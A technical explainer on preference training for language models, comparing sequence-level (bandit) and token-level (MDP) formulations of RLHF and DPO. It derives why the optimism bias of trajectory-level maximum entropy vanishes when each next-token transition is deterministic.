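# Sequence-Level and Token-Level Views of Preference Training for Language Models

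## What are the two ways of describing preference training?

Preference training adjusts a language model using human judgements about which of its responses are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit a scoring function to the judgements and then train the model to produce responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems trained this way.

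Researchers describe preference training in two ways. In one, the model takes a single action, the whole response, and receives a single reward. In the other, it takes one action per token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Both descriptions fit the same text generator, and the choice between them is mostly bookkeeping because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. Once a tool or a user also contributes to the text, appending a token can have more than one result.

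### Tokens and comparisons

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one of these tokens, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

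$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the response tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation.

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer.

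Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare responses rather than score them. In early experiments, they found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four responses, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

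A model of such data has to leave room for disagreement. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To train a reward model, engineers look for the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Liu and colleagues point out that the data can only determine differences between rewards, because adding 100 to the reward of every response changes no prediction. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove the slightly stronger result that adding any quantity that depends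 only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy.

The label attaches to the response as a whole. Nobody marked "Zuma" as the wrong word.

### One action or many

For example, the response "Jacob Zuma" has three tokens if we assume, for simplicity, that each name is one token and count the end-of-sequence token. The two descriptions treat these tokens as follows.

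| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The prompt, under the name "context" | The prefix: the prompt plus the response tokens so far |
| Action | The whole response, "Jacob Zuma" and the end token | One token: "Jacob", then "Zuma", then the end token |
| Transition | None | The new token joins the prefix |
| Reward | One number, $r(x,y)$ | A number $r(s,a)$ at each step, possibly zero |
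| End | After the single action | At the end token or the length limit |

The word "bandit" comes from slot machines. A player looks at the context, pulls one arm, collects the payout, and the game is over. For a language model, each possible response is an arm. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in some tasks, continuations of 24 tokens, which makes more than $10^{112}$ arms.

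A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard framework for modeling a sequence of decisions. It specifies states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In text generation, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *REAR*, the next state has probability 1 if it is the current prefix with the new token appended, and probability 0 otherwise. This is called a deterministic transition. A robot's transitions are usually not deterministic, since its wheels may slip and the same command can lead to different results. In text generation, all the randomness comes from the policy, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) identifies as the key difference from typical reinforcement learning.

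### The objective

A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that maximises it without restraint will drift towards text on which the estimate is wrong. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from just before preference training. The result is the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

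The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model shifts probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task. People judged only whether a continuation was, for example, cheerful, and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic.

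The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departure from the reference model. At the exact optimum, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work, each response's probability is its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small $\beta$ thus permits large departures. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta=0.05$ in most of its reinforcement learning runs. At that setting, a reward advantage of only 0.05 multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 2.7.

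The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio, and therefore the penalty, is a sum with one term per token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the bandit and the token-level MDP have the same objective when the discount factor is 1, that is, when a late reward counts as much as an early one. RLHF normally uses this discount factor.

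### What a half-finished response is worth

Unlike the bandit description, the token-level description measures how good a prefix is, using two quantities. The soft value $V(s)$ is the best achievable reward minus KL penalty from prefix $s$ to the end. The soft Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity after the model has produced token $a$, so it excludes the penalty on $a$.

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$$

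$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $V$ is zero after the end of the response. If the next state is random, the average of $V(s')$ over the possible next states replaces $V(s')$. The recursion for $V$ is the soft Bellman equation, which one solves backwards from the ends of the possible responses.

"Soft" refers to how $V$ combines the options. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $V$ approaches the largest Q-value. As $\beta$ grows, $V$ approaches the average Q-value under the reference model, because the penalty for departing from that model outweighs any gain. Papers differ in where they put the reference model. The formulas above follow Brown and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues add $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to the reward and so to $Q$, which leaves the optimal $V$ unchanged.

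These exponentials have also been used outside language models, in inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Too many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved in 1999 that one can take any function of the state, add the difference between its next and current values to each step's reward, and leave the optimal policy unchanged. The maximum entropy approach considers the probability distributions over behaviour that reproduce the relevant averages in the data, and selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. Under that distribution, the probability of a behaviour rises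 exponentially with its reward, so good behaviour is likely but mistakes are possible. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form with only two options. The reward is still not unique, but each candidate reward now gives definite probabilities that one can check against the data.

### The mismatch

Classical RLHF uses both descriptions in turn. Engineers first fit the reward model to comparisons of whole responses, as in a bandit problem. They then usually train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm for multi-step problems that needs a reward at every step and also trains a model to estimate the value of each prefix. Because the reward model gives only one score per response, which may contain hundreds of tokens, engineers must decide where to assign that score.

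The common answer is: on the last token. In PPO-based RLHF, according to *Back to Basics* (2024), only the end-of-sequence token carries the reward model's score, and every other token carries the KL term alone. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) reports the same placement in the open-source implementations of its time, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the usual one. In symbols, the reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

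$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if } t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that the reward model scores "Jacob Zuma" at −1, that $\beta$ is 0.05, and that training has so far cut the probability of "Jacob" from 0.4 to 0.2 and left the probabilities of the other two tokens unchanged. The rewards are then about +0.035 for "Jacob", 0 for "Zuma" and −1 for the end token, for a total of about −0.965. The reward for "Jacob" is positive because the trained model now produces it less often than the reference does. The KL term lowers the reward on average, but not at every token. The bandit view gives the same total as a single reward, the score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole response.

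Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its derivation stays within the bandit setting because it starts from the formula for the optimal distribution over whole responses. Some of the same researchers called this a problem in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). They observed that DPO and classical RLHF pursue the same objective, but DPO treats the response as a single arm while classical RLHF optimises token by token. They wrote that it was unclear whether methods like DPO apply to sequences in the same way as the algorithms they replace.

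*DPO Meets PPO* approached the gap from the PPO side. A multi-step algorithm should benefit from a dense reward, one given at every token, but the bandit formulation gives only a single reward for the whole response. Both complaints are about whether a result proved for whole responses still holds for the token-by-token process that actually runs, and neither shows that any training run went wrong.

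### A tree with three endings

In an example small enough to compute by hand, $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives probability 1/2 to each of two tokens, A and B, at the prompt. Token A ends the episode with reward 1. Token B leads to one more step, which gives a reward of +3 or −3 with equal probability.

| Ending | Probability before training | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 1 |
| B, then the good ending | 1/4 | +3 |
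| B, then the bad ending | 1/4 | −3 |

The table doesn't specify whether the model or the environment supplies the step after B. If the model supplies it, the two endings are two possible second tokens, and training can change their probabilities. Training can't change the probabilities when the step comes from the environment, such as a search tool that returns either a useful page or a useless one. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on models that act over several turns, makes the same distinction by treating transitions as deterministic within a single turn and as non-deterministic once feedback from an environment enters the state.

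If the model controls the step, the soft value of prefix B is $\log(\tfrac12e^{3}+\tfrac12e^{-3})\approx2.31$. The optimal policy produces the good ending more than 99% of the time and incurs a KL penalty of about 0.68. If the environment controls the step, the value of B is the average of +3 and −3, which is 0. Token A has a value of 1 in both cases, so B has the higher soft Q-value when the model controls the step and the lower one when the environment does, although the table of endings is identical. A calculation that uses only the table, and weights each ending by its probability times the exponential of its reward, gives B a value of 2.31 in both cases. When the environment controls the step, this error is called optimism bias.

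## Why is maximum entropy over trajectories too optimistic in a random environment?

The formula behind the optimism bias comes from a study of taxi drivers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, more than 100,000 miles in all, and looked for a reward function that would explain the drivers' routes. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and made its reward a weighted sum of the counts. Their model is the maximum entropy distribution from the previous section. It gives a trajectory $\tau$, the full sequence of states and actions, the probability

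$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Some earlier models applied the exponential at each intersection instead of to the whole route. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. A turn-by-turn model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the whole-route model gives each a third. They consider the uneven split a defect, partly because a turn-by-turn model may not give the best policy the highest probability. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) argues that 50-25-25 is more believable when the two routes overlap almost entirely, since a driver would hardly think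 of them as separate options. On the taxi data, the whole-route model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, slightly more than the turn-by-turn model's 77.3%.

A road map is deterministic, since a left turn always leads to the same street. For random environments, the 2008 paper starts from a list that fixes in advance which state would follow each action. Given the list, the process is deterministic and the formula above applies. One then averages over all possible lists. This average is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that $Z$ is the same for every list. They obtained

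$$P(\tau)\approx\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{R(\tau)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

This is the weighting that gives B a value of 2.31 in the A/B tree, whoever controls the second step.

The tree is small enough to check the approximation. When the environment supplies the second step, there are only two lists, one in which B leads to +3 and one in which B leads to −3. The partition function is $e^{1}+e^{3}\approx22.8$ for the good list and $e^{1}+e^{-3}\approx2.8$ for the bad one. These differ by a factor of eight, but the approximation treats them as equal. The exact average over the two lists gives B a probability of 0.45, while the approximation gives 0.79. Even 0.45 is too high for an ordinary agent, because it assumes the agent reads the list before choosing, and so takes B 88% of the time when the outcome will be good and 2% of the time when it will be bad.

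### Two backups

A backup is a rule that computes the value of an action from the values of the states that may follow. Ziebart and colleagues needed one because a road network has far too many routes to list. Their algorithm starts at the ends of the trajectories and works backwards, computing a partition function for each action and each state. With the reward attached to the action, it reads:

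$$Z_{s,a}=e^{r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Z_{s'},\qquad Z_s=\sum_a Z_{s,a}$$

If we write $Q$ for $\log Z_{s,a}$ and $V$ for $\log Z_s$, taking logarithms gives the trajectory-level backup:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]$$

The same group soon called its treatment of randomness approximate. In a follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed a recursion that averages over next states inside the exponent. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) fully corrected the problem in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They argued that the older approach treats information from the future as if it were available in advance. An agent in a random environment learns the next state only after it acts, so that state can't have influenced the action.

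The repair changes what each action's probability depends on. The ordinary conditional probability of the actions given the states lets every action depend on all the states, including later ones. The causally conditioned probability stops at the present:

$$P(A\,\|\,S)=\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})$$

Causal entropy is the average of $-\log P(A\,\|\,S)$, which adds up the uncertainty about each action given what the agent knew when it took it. Maximum causal entropy takes the environment's transition probabilities as given and chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that reproduce the averages in the data.

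The backup follows from working backwards again. Suppose we already know the best achievable value $V(s')$, reward plus causal entropy, for every state that could come next. The agent controls only its action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$, so at state $s$ it maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

The best policy makes $\pi(a\mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

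$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

and the maximum is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. This is the causal backup. With a reference model, $\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$ replaces $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the result is the soft Bellman equation from the previous section with $\beta=1$.

The two backups differ only in the order of averaging and exponentiating. The exponential function curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $e^{V}$ is at least $e$ raised to the average of $V$. Taking logarithms,

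$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The trajectory-level backup is therefore never smaller than the other, and the two are equal exactly when all the possible next states have the same value. This is true, for example, when only one next state is possible, and Mai and colleagues note that the 2008 and 2010 models are then identical. When the next states differ in value, the trajectory-level backup inflates the value of the current state, which also inflates the values of the states that lead to it.

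When the differences in value are small, the gap is about half the variance of $V(s')$. If the endings after B had rewards of ±0.3 rather than ±3, the trajectory-level value of B would be only 0.044 too high, so the 2008 assumption is reasonable when chance has little effect on the value. For other values of $\beta$, the random part of the trajectory-level backup becomes $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V/\beta}]$. As $\beta$ shrinks, this approaches the value of the best possible next state, however unlikely that state is. At $\beta=0.05$, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses for most of its runs, B would have a value of about 2.97, just below the maximum of 3.

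Inflated Q-values distort the policy when some actions are riskier than others, because the policy depends on differences between Q-values. If A were an equally risky bet around its average of 1, both actions would gain the same 2.31 and the policy would be correct.

Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the causal model has a guarantee the older approach lacks. Suppose a predictor must forecast each action from what has happened so far, and an adversary picks the behaviour that is hardest to predict among all those that match the known averages. Predicting with the maximum causal entropy distribution then gives the smallest worst-case log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens.

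Their helicopter experiment is weaker evidence for the causal backup in particular. They trained on five deliberately imperfect hovering flights in a noisy simulator, and the costs they recovered gave controllers at least as good as the demonstrations. But they compared their method with maximum margin planning, which looks for costs that make the demonstrated behaviour clearly the best and differs from their method in much more than the backup.

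### The tree with a random second step

When the environment supplies the step after B, the two backups give:

| | Trajectory-level | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $Q(A)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $Q(B)$ | $\log(\tfrac12e^{3}+\tfrac12e^{-3})\approx2.31$ | $\tfrac12(3)+\tfrac12(-3)=0$ |
| Probability of choosing B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Chance of +3 after B, according to the model | 99.8% | 50% |
| Value at the prompt, according to the model | 1.86 | 0.62 |
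| True expected reward | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The probability of B is $e^{Q(B)}/(e^{Q(A)}+e^{Q(B)})$, since the reference model gives the two tokens equal probability. B's average reward is 0, so the true expected reward is the probability of A.

The reference model chooses A half the time and earns 0.5 without any training. Optimising with the trajectory-level backup lowers this to 0.21. As the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ goes to zero, the trajectory-level policy chooses B almost every time and earns almost nothing, while the causal policy settles on A and earns 1.

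*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes a harsher version called RiskyPath. The safe route takes two steps to a goal with a reward of 1. A shortcut takes one step and leads with equal probability to the same goal or to a state with a reward of −100. If each final state gives its reward once, without discounting, the shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, but its trajectory-level value is $1-\log2\approx0.31$, only 0.69 less than the safe route's. The resulting policy takes the shortcut a third of the time, for an expected reward of about −15.8. Changing the −100 to −1,000,000 would barely change the policy, because $e^{-100}$ is already negligible.

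Discounting can make the problem worse. With a small enough discount factor, the trajectory-level model prefers the shortcut outright, because the safe route takes longer to reach the goal. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point this out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the same task, which is a simplified version of an example in Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

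The error also distorts rewards that researchers infer from behaviour, which was the original purpose of these models. Freire and colleagues warn that an algorithm that mishandles randomness may infer that the reward favours the risky path. In the A/B tree, suppose that a demonstrator follows the causal policy and takes B 27% of the time. A researcher knows that B pays +3 or −3 with equal chances and fits the reward of A using the trajectory-level model. That model values B at 2.31, so it can match the demonstrator's choices only if A's reward is 3.31, when the true reward is 1. A system that relied on the fitted reward would keep choosing A even if B were changed to pay a guaranteed +3.

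*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, lists the bias from random environments among the main theoretical drawbacks of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and refers readers to the causal version. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still uses the older form, putting the dynamics into the trajectory distribution when it extends the method to stochastic environments.

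### What a successful run reveals

The probability of 0.79 for B is correct if we condition on every step being "optimal", but that is a different problem from the original one. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the trajectory-level model by attaching a binary variable to each step, which marks the step as optimal with probability $e^{r}$, and then computing the distribution over trajectories given that every step was optimal.

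A probability can't exceed 1, so we subtract the largest reward, 3, from the reward of each ending in the tree. Ending A then has reward −2 and counts as a success with probability 0.14. After B, the good ending has reward 0 and always counts as a success, while the bad ending has reward −6 and counts with probability about 0.002. Suppose an agent picks A or B with equal probability, and an observer learns only that the run was a success. By Bayes' rule, the run began with B with probability 0.79, and if it did, the good ending followed with probability 0.998.

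Both numbers correctly describe successful runs, but they are a poor basis for choosing an action beforehand, just as the fact that every lottery winner bought a ticket is not a good reason to buy one.

The conditioning changes the probabilities of the environment's moves as well as those of the agent's actions. Levine's posterior dynamics, the transition probabilities given success, are

$$P(s'\mid s,a,\text{success})=\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}}{\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]}$$

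In this posterior, each possible next state gains or loses probability according to its value. The trajectory-level policy takes its action probabilities from the posterior, and it would be sensible if the environment followed the posterior's transition probabilities too. But the environment keeps its original probabilities, so even a policy that always chose B would produce the sequence "B, then +3" only half the time, while the trajectory-level distribution gives it a probability of 0.785. Gleave and Toyer make the general point that if a transition has probability $\epsilon$, no policy can give a trajectory that contains it a probability above $\epsilon$, however high the reward.

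Levine describes the model as one in which the agent may influence the dynamics, but pays a penalty for moving them away from the truth. A standard identity makes this exact:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]=\max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\big[V(s')\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution over next states and $q$ is any other distribution. After B, the best $q$ puts 99.8% on the good ending. This raises the average value from 0 to about 2.99, and subtracting the KL divergence of 0.68 leaves 2.31. A language model that writes the second token itself can move from $p$ to $q$ and get the higher average. When the environment controls the step, the agent can't change the distribution, so its average value stays at 0 even though the formula still gives 2.31.

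The penalty for choosing a lucky outcome is also small. Gleave and Toyer move the transition probabilities into the exponent, where each trajectory's reward becomes $R(\tau)+\sum_t\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and call the added term a "log cost". Choosing the good ending with certainty incurs a penalty of $\log2\approx0.69$, whether the stakes are 3 or 3,000. Even for a one-in-a-million outcome, the penalty is less than 14.

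### Entropy that the agent doesn't produce

There is another way to go wrong, which is to reward the agent for the entropy of whole trajectories. By the chain rule, this entropy has two parts, which Gleave and Toyer write out for the general case with discounting. Without discounting, and for a fixed starting state, they are

$$H(S,A)=\underbrace{\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{the environment's entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_t H(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}$$

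An agent that maximises the sum has a reason to seek out random outcomes merely because they are random.

Suppose every reward in the tree is zero and the environment's coin is fair. Neither token is then better than the other, and maximum causal entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. Maximum trajectory entropy gives B a probability of 2/3, because this makes the three endings equally likely. The agent gets a bonus of $\log2$ each time the environment's coin determines the next move. In the model of a driver, entropy measures what the observer can't predict about the driver's choices, and a coin flipped by someone else doesn't make those choices less predictable.

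With the original rewards restored, the same bonus raises the value of B from 0 to 0.69 and its probability from 0.27 to 0.42. This probability is still well below 0.79, so the entropy bonus and the tilted dynamics are related but distinct errors. The 2008 weighting includes the log-probability of each transition, and the average of these log-probabilities under the true dynamics is exactly minus the environment's entropy. The bonus would therefore cancel if the outcomes kept their true probabilities. But the trajectory-level model can change those probabilities, which leaves the KL penalty from the identity above and an average reward computed under the wrong probabilities.

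### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to forbid the change. He treats the posterior over successful trajectories as a target and approximates it with a distribution whose transition probabilities must be the true ones:

$$q(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,q(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Only the action probabilities $q(a_t\mid s_t)$ can vary. This is a form of variational inference, a technique that replaces a difficult distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. "Closest" here means the smallest KL divergence from $q$ to the target, and minimising it is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of success. Jensen's inequality supplies the bound:

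$$\log P(\text{success})\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log q(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]+\text{constant}$$

The transition probabilities cancel on the right because they are the same in $q$ and in the model. This leaves expected reward plus causal entropy, under the environment's actual dynamics. Maximising it backwards from the last step, as in the earlier derivation, gives $Q=r+\mathbb{E}[V]$. Levine has set $q$ equal to $p$ in the identity with the maximum over $q$, which removes the KL penalty and leaves the plain average.

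With the reference model included and the rewards back on their original scale, the left side of the bound is 1.86 in the A/B tree, and the best policy brings the right side up to 0.62. The gap of 1.24 is the KL divergence between the distribution of runs the best policy produces with a fair coin and the distribution of successful runs. In most uses of variational inference, a richer family of distributions would reduce a gap like this. Here a richer family would have to include distributions in which the environment's coin is no longer fair, so the agent has no action that could close the gap.

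## Why does the optimism vanish for next-token generation?

When a language model appends "Jacob" to a prompt, only one text can result: the prompt followed by "Jacob". The average over next states in each backup therefore has a single term. If $s'$ is the only possible next prefix, the trajectory-level backup becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log e^{V(s')/\beta}=r(s,a)+V(s')$$

which is the causal backup. The Jensen gap is zero at every prefix, for any reward function and any $\beta$.

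Engineers who treat the response as one action use a formula for the probability of the whole response instead of running a backup. It takes a few more steps to show that this formula and the token-by-token recursion give the same model.

### From token probabilities to response probabilities

For a prompt $x$, the response-level formula is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

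To check that $\pi^*$ maximises the KL-regularised objective, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and substitute this into the objective. The reference model cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and the best achievable value is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

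At the token level, the optimal policy adjusts each reference probability according to the soft values:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Let $s_1$ be the prompt and let $s_{t+1}$ be $s_t$ with the token $y_t$ appended. Then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)\big]\Big)$$

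Because only one next prefix is possible, $Q(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+V(s_{t+1})$. Each step adds the value of the next prefix, and the following step subtracts it again. The value after the end of the response is zero, so all that remains of the sum is the total reward minus $V(x)$:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid s_t)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{V(x)/\beta}}$$

This has the same numerator as the response-level formula. Under both formulas, the probabilities of all responses add up to one, so the denominators must be equal too, and $Z(x)=e^{V(x)/\beta}$. The response-level optimum and the token-level optimal policy are therefore the same distribution. Dividing the reward differently among the tokens doesn't change this distribution, as long as the total is $r(x,y)$.

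In a random environment, the cancellation fails because $Q$ contains the average value of the possible next states, but the next step subtracts the value of the state that actually occurred. In the A/B tree where the environment flips a coin after B, the average is 0. A lucky run subtracts 3 and leaves −3, which offsets the reward of +3, while an unlucky run leaves +3, which offsets the reward of −3. This leftover term removes the effect of luck from the probability of choosing B, and the trajectory-level formula is wrong because it omits the term.

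The cancellation also requires a discount factor of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step would add 99% of the next prefix's value and the following step would subtract the full value, so the remainder would depend on the path. Varying $\beta$ across positions would cause a similar mismatch.

### The KL penalty

The penalty splits into tokens as well:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

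The first equality holds because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The second comes from averaging over $y_t$ with the earlier tokens fixed, since the average log-ratio at a prefix is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions there. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The outer average covers the prefixes that the trained model produces, so a prefix it never reaches adds nothing to the penalty, however much the two models differ there.

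*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the chain rule for random as well as deterministic transitions. Both policies act in the same environment, so its transition probabilities appear in the numerator and denominator of each ratio and cancel. Plain entropy has no denominator to cancel these probabilities, so the environment's entropy remained in the previous section.

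If the model writes every token, we can turn any distribution over responses into a policy by dividing the probability of each prefix by the probability of the prefix one token shorter. Choosing a distribution over responses is then the same as choosing a policy. The bandit and the token-level MDP therefore maximise the same objective over the same set, so they have the same optimum. This second proof doesn't use the Bellman equation. When a random environment, such as a tool, writes some of the tokens, there are many distributions over complete texts that no policy can produce. The response-level formula can give one of these distributions, as it did in the A/B tree with the environment's coin.

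A text can have several token sequences, for example if the vocabulary contains "Zuma" as well as "Z" and "uma". This doesn't affect the result if the reward depends only on the text. The reference probability of each sequence is then multiplied by the same factor, $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, so the text's total probability is its total reference probability times that factor.

### Many prompts

Gleave and Toyer prove the corresponding result for maximum causal entropy without a reference model. If an MDP has deterministic transitions, a deterministic initial state and no discounting, the causal model gives each trajectory that the dynamics allow the probability $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$, where $Z=e^{V(s_0)}$, and gives every other trajectory probability zero.

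The condition on the initial state seems to exclude language models, since users send many different prompts. Just before the end of the proof, the probability of a trajectory is

$$\frac{I(s_0)}{e^{V(s_0)}}\,e^{R(\tau)}$$

where $I(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in $s_0$. With only one possible start, $I(s_0)=1$ and the fraction is a constant. With several, the fraction differs from one start to another, and no single $Z$ works for all trajectories.

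The response-level formula meets the condition by normalising separately for each prompt. $Z(x)$ sums over only the responses to $x$, so each prompt is a separate problem with one starting state. This is common in work on sequence models. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), for example, defines a separate partition function $Z(C)$ for each context $C$.

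If we instead normalised over all prompts together, the probability of a prompt would become

$$P(x)=\frac{I(x)\,Z(x)}{\sum_{x'}I(x')\,Z(x')}$$

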